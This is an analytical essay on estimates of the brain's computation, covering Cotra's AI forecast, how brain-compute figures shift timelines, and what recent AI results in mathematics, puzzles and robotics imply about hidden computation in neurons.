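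For her 2020 forecast of AI, discussed below, Ajeya Cotra tried to count all the operations in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. Her central figure was about 10^41 FLOP, equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s for a billion years. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, because these tiny worms are so numerous. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the forecast, gives the total as 10^45 FLOP, but that was not Cotra's central figure.

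Very little of that neural activity was a search for better brains. A worm's neurons mostly control its movement, and natural selection depends only on which worms leave offspring. Engineers who understand a problem can skip most of the trials. The total is therefore better treated as a generous upper limit on the compute needed for the search than as an estimate of it.

Machines have also benefited from evolution, since people with evolved brains designed the models and wrote the text they learned from. If evolution's compute is added to the human total, a good part of it should be added to the machine's too. Adding it to the human total alone would settle the comparison in advance, because 10^26 and 10^30 are both tiny beside 10^41, and the choice between the three brain estimates would no longer matter. Lifetime compute is the better match for the question of how much computation it takes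 to learn, given a design that works. Evolution's total is relevant to how much computation it might take to find such a design with no understanding at all.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used these quantities to forecast when "transformative AI", AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, would arrive. Her report set out several guesses, based on biology, at how much computation it would take to train such a system, and gave each of these "anchors" a weight.

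Most of the anchors start from the brain's running compute, for which Cotra relied on Carlsmith's work. She adjusted this figure because a machine might need more operations than a brain for the same job, then estimated how much training a model of that size would need. That amount depends on the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback is immediate for predicting the next word but may take years for running a company. Cotra made separate calculations for short, medium and long horizons.

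Some made-up numbers show how much the horizon can matter. Suppose the model runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has to learn from 10^13 examples:

one second per example: 10^16 × 1 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP

one hour per example: 10^16 × 3,600 × 10^13 ≈ 4 × 10^32 FLOP

one year per example: 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^36 FLOP

Other anchors were the computation done over a human lifetime and over all of evolution. Together they gave a range of possible compute requirements, assuming the algorithms of 2020.

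The other half of the model projects how much computation people will be able to use. Cotra projected how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run and how many FLOPs a dollar would buy, then multiplied the two. She also assumed that better algorithms would keep reducing the computation required. Researchers often combine these trends as "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. For each possible requirement, the forecast date is the year when the available computation reaches it. Astral Codex Ten summarised the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

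### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked far too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that included AI speeding up AI research, and got a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data collected by Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation, but they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

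Algorithms account for most of the difference. Cotra assumed they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200 per cent, a tripling. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about four times as efficient and the second about 240 times. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra based her rate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best of 2012. The last needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, an improvement of some 70 per cent a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not yet on transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time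 on this input than on any other. Later work found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slow on tasks, such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the easy gains.

More recent estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to follow progress for long, so the paper uses models that had been run on several tests to place all the tests and models on one scale. At sixfold a year, the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls a thousandfold in just under four years, compared with more than six years at Epoch's rate and 26 at Cotra's.

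A sixfold gain combined with Epoch's 3.6-fold growth in physical compute would make algorithms responsible for 58 per cent of progress, measured in powers of ten. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, gives a guess just above that, 60 to 80 per cent. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests, which would make the measured rate too high.

A single yearly rate also doesn't show that the efficiency of today's algorithms depends on how much compute goes into them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run at 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

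Other figures also suggest that the number of operations is a loose guide to ability. Epoch estimates in Transformer that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded.

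Critics had doubted the forecast from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He was right that Cotra's dates were late but so far wrong about the cause, because the systems that have overtaken her forecast are descendants of those she had in mind. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the result depended on computation getting cheaper for decades. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the weak point.

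David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, criticized how Cotra got from brains to machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes him as saying that she put machines about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. She had compared human inventions with natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the algorithms of 2020. This is a good objection, and it bears directly on the brain estimate because an adjustment of 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 300, could hide much of the gap between a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s and one at 10^18.

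Another commenter in the Astral Codex Ten discussion offered a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have favoured a respectable-sounding date and Cotra might have offset a higher rate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. She did have some freedom in choosing inputs, since she shortened her forecast in 2022 by making several changes at once. Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, replied that the study she used was nearly the only one available on algorithmic progress, and that using its rate unaltered would still have given a date much too late. The figures support his second point, since the study's rate of 70 per cent a year is far below 200 per cent.

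### A brain a thousand times larger

If the brain estimate in such a forecast rises, the forecast date moves back by the time it takes effective compute to make up the difference:

delay in years = log(increase in requirement) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Increase in training requirement | Doubling every year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
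| 10^6 | 20 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 10^12 | 40 years | 22 years | 12 years |

If the brain estimate is a thousand times higher, the training requirement for the anchor based on a human lifetime also rises a thousandfold, as in the first row. The requirement can rise more for the anchors with a horizon, because a larger model usually needs more examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the size of the model, a model a thousand times larger needs a million times as much training, as in the second row. A brain estimate a million times higher would give the increase in the third row. Even the evolution anchor would rise if worms' neurons do as much hidden computation as ours. But hidden computation in ion channels and slow chemistry could add many operations to a model of the brain without adding adjustable weights, and then the extra examples would be unnecessary.

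The columns that assume fast growth are the least reliable for long delays. You thought a company was unlikely to sustain tenfold annual growth in capacity, calling that unrealistic and even a fivefold increase ambitious. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the economy forever, and once its growth slows, only cheaper chips and better algorithms are left to close the gap. A forecast that pointed to mid-century would therefore be delayed by more than one that pointed to 2030.

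With quick growth, though, a factor of a thousand matters less than it sounds. Cotra's error about algorithms was as damaging, because assuming 1.3-fold progress a year when the true rate is threefold makes a forecast wrong by a factor of a thousand after a little over eight years. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping all the anchors except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast, because the high and low guesses roughly cancelled out.

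All of these delay estimates assume that the performance version of the hidden-computation hypothesis is true. If only the mechanism version is true, the compute requirement for transformative AI does not change.

### Automation and digital minds

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI might change the economy, using part of Cotra's approach. Investment pays for chips and research, which together increase effective compute. The compute used for training determines what fraction of economic tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in more AI.

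The model's users choose how much compute full automation requires. If they base that number on the brain, uncertainty about the brain's compute affects the economic results in two ways. A thousandfold higher training requirement delays automation and the extra output that would have paid for more chips, so the delay could be longer than a calculation with fixed growth suggests. If running the AI takes a thousand times more compute, the same hardware supports a thousandth as many AI workers. The model also treats algorithmic progress as a single number that is the same at every scale. Its developers list this as a limitation, and Davidson's example shows that it is unrealistic.

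Estimates of how many digital minds might exist can depend on the estimate of the brain's compute in the same way. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. In one of his two methods, he projects the capacity of AI chips, assumes some share of it goes to digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals. If each individual needs as much compute as a brain, raising the brain estimate a thousandfold cuts the count by the same factor.

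Shiller's other method doesn't depend on the brain estimate, because it starts from how many AI companions, assistants and workers people are likely to want. He expects demand to be a tighter limit than compute in most cases. He defines digital minds by observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, which a program could show while using far fewer operations than a brain. If digital minds did need as much computation as a brain, his conclusion would hold on a low brain estimate but might not on a high one.

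The choice changes the count enormously. At peak speed, OpenAI's 500,000 chips could do enough arithmetic for about 185 million streams of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 13 tokens per second. That would be enough for 500,000 brains if a brain computes at 10^15 FLOP/s, but not enough for even one at 10^21.

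## What AI results imply about hidden computation in the brain

How many human minds a data centre could match depends on how much computation human abilities need. What AI systems achieve, and with how much computation, is evidence about that need. The argument has three steps:

1. If human performance on a task requires far more than 10^15 FLOP/s, a system that uses much less should fail at it.
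2. AI systems that use much less match or beat people at many such tasks.
3. So those tasks do not require the extra computation.

The conclusion contradicts the performance version of the hidden-computation hypothesis, which is that human abilities depend on the extra computation. It has little bearing on the mechanism version, which concerns only how much computation it takes to simulate the brain.

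### Vision, speech and translation

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. To avoid equating synaptic activity with arithmetic operations, he treated both the brain and the software as black boxes. He took programs that did a narrow task about as well as people, worked out how many FLOP/s each needed to run at human speed, and guessed what share of the brain's activity goes to the same task.

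For vision he used Google's Inception network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. He put the visual cortex at more than 10 per cent of the brain and supposed that 1 per cent of it could do Inception's job. That is 0.1 per cent of the brain:

10^10 FLOP/s ÷ 0.001 = 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain

Drexler did the same for Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes spoken English and Mandarin, and for Google's translation system working at one sentence a second. All three results were well below 10^15 FLOP/s. He concluded that a machine of that speed, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably had at least as much raw computing capacity as a brain.

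The shares are guesses, and Drexler acknowledged that no part of the brain does exactly what these programs do. But rough shares are enough for the argument, because a high estimate of the brain's computation requires assuming that seeing, hearing and translating each take an implausibly small part of it. If the brain has 10^11 neurons, each neuron averages 10^7 FLOP/s when the whole brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, and 10^10 when it runs at 10^21. The last two columns of the table, which are not Drexler's, use these rates to convert each program's computation into an equivalent number of neurons.

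| Task | Program's FLOP/s | Drexler's share of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain | Equivalent neurons at 10^18 | At 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Translating | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 | 10,000 | 10 |

By the highest estimate, a single neuron has enough computing power to classify photographs about as well as a person, and ten neurons have enough to translate between languages. Yet Carlsmith estimates that the primary visual cortex alone contains between 300 million and 3 billion neurons. Either nearly all of their computation is for something other than tasks like these, or most of it is not useful computation.

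These programs were less capable than their scores suggested. Carlsmith cites a test in which image classifiers did 40 to 45 per cent worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs chosen to remove the biases of the usual collections. A later network did much better on ObjectNet, but needed about 100 times as many FLOPs per image as the efficient classifier in Carlsmith's estimate. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug. But even if human vision takes 1,000 times as much computation as Inception, a brain running at 10^21 FLOP/s would need only 1,000 neurons to do it.

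### Carlsmith's three tasks

Recognising a photograph is a small part of what people do. In 2020 Carlsmith gave three harder examples of human ability: solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, within six hours. He meant them as illustrations rather than as a test of AI, so they are useful now because no AI company chose them to suit its product.

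The Putnam result is the clearest. On 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave the company Axiom the twelve problems as each half of the exam began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its system, AxiomProver, solved eight by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

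AxiomProver therefore missed Carlsmith's time limit on four problems. *LEAP* (2026) describes a later system that also solved all twelve, in a total of 822 minutes. AxiomProver took 2,682 minutes, and a third system, Numina-Lean-Agent, took 3,889. If the problems run in parallel, 822 minutes of work could fit into six hours, unless one problem takes up most of those minutes.

Carlsmith also specified the usual judging criteria, which for the Putnam means that judges read proofs in ordinary language. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, come closer to meeting that condition. In July 2026 the IMO's organisers gave full marks to two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The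 best AI systems had solved five of the six problems in 2025 and four in 2024. An investor reported perfect scores for four more models in 2026, but AI agents graded their work, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report.

The software task is harder to score, because "complex" has no fixed meaning. A Lean proof is itself a program, so the Putnam runs give one measure. Axiom reports that the quickest solution took 43 minutes and 340 lines, which is within Carlsmith's hour, and the longest took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines. But a Lean problem is unusually well defined, and the checker shows at once whether a solution works. Most software has to satisfy people who have not said exactly what they want. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now work on this kind of software for long periods, testing and revising it, but no timed exam compares them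 with programmers as neatly as the Putnam compares AI with students.

Reviewing a *Nature* paper gives the argument the least support. Carlsmith's standard was the quality of an average reviewer, which can't be checked against an answer key. He remarked in a note that GPT-3 might already have met it in 2020, depending on one's opinion of peer review. The grading of the four IMO models was similar, in that AI agents did a reviewer's job and observers gave their verdict less weight than the organisers'. This task should not be counted as either a clear success or a failure for machines.

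### Problems that had defeated mathematicians

Open problems test AI differently from contest problems, which have known solutions that a good student can find in an hour or so. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research questions in a trial called First Proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released AI solutions to problems from across mathematics. The solutions filled 722 papers, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

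The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, had gone unproven since 1859. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that two independent groups had checked it by the next day.

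On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about how many additions and multiplications a formula needs. For example, the determinant and the permanent are almost identical formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly even for a large grid, but nobody had found a general method of doing so for the permanent. The proofs establish that no such method exists. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Czech news report, adds that Anthropic's proof passed three separate computer checkers.

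That theorem also illustrates what it takes to establish a computing requirement. It rules out every efficient arithmetic method, including those nobody has thought of. No comparable theorem exists for holding a conversation or recognising a face, so the claim that such abilities require 10^21 FLOP/s depends on indirect evidence from biology.

### How much computation the machines used

A modern system may write millions of tokens before it answers and run many copies of a model at once, so running it can take much more compute than producing a single stream of text. The eight problems that AxiomProver solved during the six-hour exam took 1,299 minutes in total, so it must have worked on several at a time. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a longer run on the same exam, in which a team of Claude agents worked for about three days, twelve times as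 long as a student gets.

For AxiomProver we can estimate the total. The times and token counts that Axiom published add up to about 105 million tokens for the twelve problems. Axiom did not publish the size of its model, so suppose that it needs as many operations per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 2.1 × 10^11:

1.05 × 10^8 tokens × 2.1 × 10^11 FLOPs ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP

A student's brain works on the exam for six hours, or 21,600 seconds:

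| Brain's FLOP/s | Operations in six hours | Compared with AxiomProver |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^19 | the same |
| 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 1,000 times more |
| 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1,000,000 times more |

So on the low estimate, AxiomProver used as much computation as one student's brain. It did not use "much less than 10^15 FLOP/s", so its success is not evidence that the brain needs less than that. But it used far less than a brain would on either of the higher estimates. The total leaves out attention and perhaps some of the text the model had to read, and the model may be larger than Kimi. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, AxiomProver would have used only a tenth as much computation as a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s.

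Other systems show how widely the computation per problem varies. *MechMath* (2026) describes a prover that averaged about a million tokens on each of the eleven Putnam problems it solved. With a model of Kimi's size, that takes as much computation as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in three and a half minutes. On the four IMO problems it solved, the prover averaged eight million tokens, or about 28 minutes of the same brain's computation.

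At the other extreme, a leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 with a budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. The chip peaks at about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the budget allows up to 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 36 hours to perform that many operations, but a student has an average of only half an hour per problem. A brain at 10^18 FLOP/s would take about two minutes, and one at 10^21 about an eighth of a second.

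The companies haven't published how much computation they used to prove the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP. Even so, the highest brain estimate, 10^21 FLOP/s, looks implausible beside these proofs. At that rate, a mathematician who worked for 30 years would perform about 10^30 operations, and a million H100 chips at peak speed would need the same 30 years to match that. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be 10^24, which a thousand H100s could match in twelve days. Until the companies publish their figures, these proofs can't show whether the brain runs at 10^15 or 10^18 FLOP/s.

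Human help makes such cases even harder to interpret. If Alpöge's brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, it may have performed most of the operations in the collaboration. The contests are clearer evidence because nobody helped the machines during the IMO or AxiomProver during the Putnam.

Small budgets have also been enough for some minor open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where people lent AI agents to work on such problems, using only the ordinary subscriptions they already had. Many of the 2,616 problems the site lists as solved concern number sequences. Its results include proofs of wrongly stated problems, results that were already known and proofs still awaiting review.

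### If machines use different methods

Machines may reach the same answers as people by different methods. One Putnam problem concerned which pairs of 2,025 matrices give the same product in either order. Axiom's mathematicians tried algebra and found only a few special cases, while AxiomProver turned the problem into a much easier question about directions in three-dimensional space. On another problem, a mathematician found a solution that one picture could explain, while AxiomProver wrote 1,061 lines that checked every case.

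This matters only if "requires" means "requires when done the brain's way". A task's true requirement is the least computation that any method needs, so one efficient method is enough to refute a high figure, even if it works nothing like human thought. Better methods can turn up even for tasks that experts have studied for decades. On 24 November OpenAI published a method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For n measurements, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n × log n, and nobody had improved on that for more than 60 years. The new one takes about n × √(log n). The brain may well perform 10^18 operations per second on a task that a better method could do with 10^15, in which case a machine could do the task without matching the brain's computation.

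The Putnam may also be a poor test of the brain's capacity. People may do mathematics as clumsily as they do long multiplication, using a vast computer that evolution never adapted to the task. Vision and hearing are fairer tests, since detecting food and predators mattered for hundreds of millions of years. Drexler compared these abilities in brains and machines, and the machines again needed little computation. His programs were narrow, but the mathematical systems reason at length about new problems, so each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other.

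### If training has stored the answers

A program can do a task with very few operations if all the answers are stored beforehand. Carlsmith sets aside such giant look-up tables because they replace computation with an absurd amount of memory. Language models are trained on a large part of the world's writing, and training them takes far more computation than answering any one question.

A system may have stored the answers to old exam questions. PutnamBench collects 672 past Putnam problems, many with published solutions. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that its system had solved all of them by 25 August 2026, at an average cost of about $74. This is weaker evidence than solving twelve new problems on the day of the exam. Solving a previously unsolved problem is stronger evidence still, because there was no answer to store.

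Training could instead store techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems. He was stunned because the two problems were so different. The model had learned the trick from people, but it still had to notice that the trick applied. Students also rely on stored techniques, so these can't disqualify only the machine. Sauer repeats a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and uses them again and again.

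One could also count the whole training run as part of the computation needed to pass the exam. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave for most of the Claude models released in 2026, equals a hundred human lifetimes of computation at 10^15 FLOP/s, a tenth of one at 10^18 and only a ten-thousandth of one at 10^21. The objection is therefore a much better defense of the middle estimate than of the highest one. It also implies that the extra computation is supposedly needed to learn a task rather than to perform it, and people do learn from far less data than machines do.

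### If the tests miss most of what the brain does

Contest problems have short, exact statements and definite answers. They are hard for people, with only seven perfect scores out of 666, even though the organisers design them for techniques that a keen high-school student would know. Some people dismiss success on them because the techniques are restricted, a view that Bradford (2026), himself a high-school student, reports and rejects in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests in which human judges give AI proofs zero marks for using advanced results from research papers, so that a model can't win by knowing more than a student.

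AI's success in mathematics shows that mathematics does not need the extra computation, but it is weaker evidence about tasks such as judging a person's mood or running a business. Even so, a hypothesis about the brain in general should also apply to its hardest intellectual work. Dendrites and proteins are as active in a mathematician's cortex as in anyone else's. If they add a thousandfold to what the brain can usefully do, it would be strange if none of that helped on a six-hour mathematics exam.

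A defender can rightly answer that most of the brain is busy with other things during the exam, such as seeing the page and keeping the body upright, but the share left for mathematics would have to be tiny. If a student devotes 1 per cent of a brain at 10^21 FLOP/s to the Putnam, that part performs 2 × 10^23 operations in six hours, about 10,000 times AxiomProver's total. To match AxiomProver's total, the student would have to use only one millionth of the brain. For a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s, the share is a thousandth, which is small but easier to believe.

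### An example with probabilities

Bayes' rule can combine these considerations. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that, before looking at AI, someone gives a 50 per cent chance that an accurate simulation of the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, 30 per cent that it needs 10^18, and 20 per cent that it needs 10^21. These are beliefs about the mechanism version. The person also thinks that if a simulation is that expensive, there is a one in five chance that human abilities need all of the extra computation. Otherwise 10^15 is enough for them. The beliefs about performance are then:

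10^18: 30% × 1/5 = 6%

10^21: 20% × 1/5 = 4%

10^15: the remaining 90%

By late 2026, machines using roughly 10^15 FLOP/s match people on a wide range of hard intellectual tasks. If human abilities need only 10^15 FLOP/s, the probability of this evidence can be put at 50 per cent, since people might have failed to find the right software. If human abilities need 10^18, it can be put at 5 per cent, and if they need 10^21, at 1 per cent. The last two are not zero because the tests could be misleading or the estimates of the machines' computation could be wrong.

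10^15: 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.4500

10^18: 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.0030

10^21: 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004

The total is 0.4534, and dividing each product by it gives the new beliefs about performance. For the mechanism version, each simulation that needs a lot of computation has a four in five chance of making no difference to performance. If a simulation needs 10^18, for example, the probability of the evidence is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41, not much below 0.50.

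| FLOP/s | Needed for human abilities: before | After | Needed for an accurate simulation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 90% | 99.2% | 50% | 55% |
| 10^18 | 6% | 0.7% | 30% | 27% |
| 10^21 | 4% | 0.1% | 20% | 18% |

The chance that human abilities need more than 10^15 FLOP/s falls from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent, while the chance that an accurate simulation of the brain needs more than that falls only from 50 per cent to 45 per cent. Someone can therefore accept every AI result and still believe that neurons are extremely complicated.

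The result doesn't depend on starting out as a sceptic. Someone who is certain that the brain wastes nothing must think that matching human abilities takes as much computation as simulating the brain. This person starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for both versions and ends with about 94, 6 and 1. The probability of the mechanism version now falls sharply too, because the person assumed that both versions require the same amount of computation.

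The 5 and 1 per cent figures matter most. Someone who thinks mathematics is an unusual skill that machines would master with little compute, even if ordinary human ability needed 10^18 FLOP/s, might replace the 5 per cent with 25. The evidence would then favour 10^15 over 10^18 by only two to one instead of ten to one. Applying the rule again for each new contest or theorem, as if they were independent, would also be a mistake. Similar models produced most of these results, so a tenth success in mathematics adds much less evidence than the first.

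### Narrowing the hypothesis

After each AI result, a believer in hidden computation can say that the brain's extra operations serve some other ability. This can be reasonable, since scientists often learn that a claim holds in fewer cases than they first thought, but it depends on how the new claim is made.

A fair narrowing names the ability before machines have it and explains why that ability should need the computation. For example, someone might argue that slow chemistry inside synapses lets people learn from a single experience, and predict that no machine running below 10^17 FLOP/s will learn as fast, however good its software. A single machine that did so would prove them wrong. Someone who said in June 2026, after First Proof, that research mathematics needs 10^18 FLOP/s would also have made a testable claim, but it would have looked doubtful by October.

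The narrower claim, that the hidden computation serves only physical skill, gives no reason to expect a delay in automating programming or mathematics. If the argument for hidden computation was that neurons are too complex for any machine with modest computing power to match, and such machines then matched them at mathematics, the same argument deserves less trust when someone applies it to walking.

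The claim that the brain does far more computation than estimated becomes untestable if the extra computation is tied only to whatever machines can't do yet. Whenever a machine gains a new ability, defenders can say the extra computation serves the abilities machines still lack. The claim is also untestable if its defenders won't say what amount of computation, or what performance, would change their minds.

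People who favour low estimates can also explain away contrary evidence. Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, so they can blame every failure of a machine on software that nobody has written yet. They too should say what evidence would count against their view. One candidate is an ability at which machines stay far behind people through years of better algorithms and training, and catch up only when the compute used to run them approaches 10^18 FLOP/s.

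## What people still do better, and whether more computation explains it

Defenders of hidden computation can still point to things people do better than AI, most of which involve learning. A child learns to talk from far less language than an AI model is trained on. Adults keep learning for decades without losing most of what they already know. If hidden computation makes this possible, machines should lag wherever they have little experience to learn from, and should catch up mainly as their compute grows.

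### Games without instructions

Early in 2026, unfamiliar puzzles looked like one of the clearest examples of what people did better than AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent.

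The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)^2, up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs ten times as many actions scores 1 per cent, and one that needs a fifth more scores 69 per cent. Thinking between moves does not affect the score, so the test measures sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs, rather than how much computation it uses.

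People's lead shrank within nine months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from December for models tested with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember from earlier moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent this way, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 81.2 per cent. Astra scored 100 per cent with the other harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

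More computation can't explain the difference in scores between the two harnesses. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the other, at about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second run cost less because the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning, so the model didn't have to repeat it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar increase for an earlier model.

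ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so that figure needs some caution.

The models may also have become more familiar with the games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, almost four times the previous record, but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes Ning's view that this pattern fits training on similar games. Such training would make the scores weaker evidence of learning from scratch, but the improvement would still have come from better training data, not from a brain-sized increase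 in computation.

### Physical work and learning on the job

The evidence on physical skill is thinner. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That failure rate is high for a production line, since a worker who sorted a part every ten seconds would make a mistake about every four minutes at that rate. Sorting parts is also much easier than repairing a pipe in an unfamiliar house.

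Several things besides computation could hold robots back. People have written trillions of words that a language model can learn from, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel as they work. Robot hands are also less sensitive and flexible than human ones, and a robot has to respond within a fraction of a second. A defender of hidden computation would predict that a robot with the same hands and training data would become much more skilful if its controller had a thousand times more compute. If better hands or more recordings helped more, computation wouldn't be the main problem.

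The hypothesis has a more specific role in continual learning. Most AI models' weights stay fixed after training, so these models learn on the job only by keeping a record of what has happened and rereading it. That can be enough for a game, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest, but after months of work the record becomes too long to reread at every step. Changing the weights instead tends to overwrite what the model learned before.

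Benna and Fusi's model, in which a synapse has variables that change at different speeds, addresses this problem and is one of the better proposals for what the extra chemistry at a synapse might do. At the top of Carlsmith's estimate, it would raise the brain estimate thirtyfold, from 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. People's ability to keep learning could therefore depend entirely on this mechanism without raising the brain estimate a thousandfold.

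### A lifetime of words

The gap in sample efficiency is easiest to measure for language. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about 10^13 words or tokens. By these figures, the models train on 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language.

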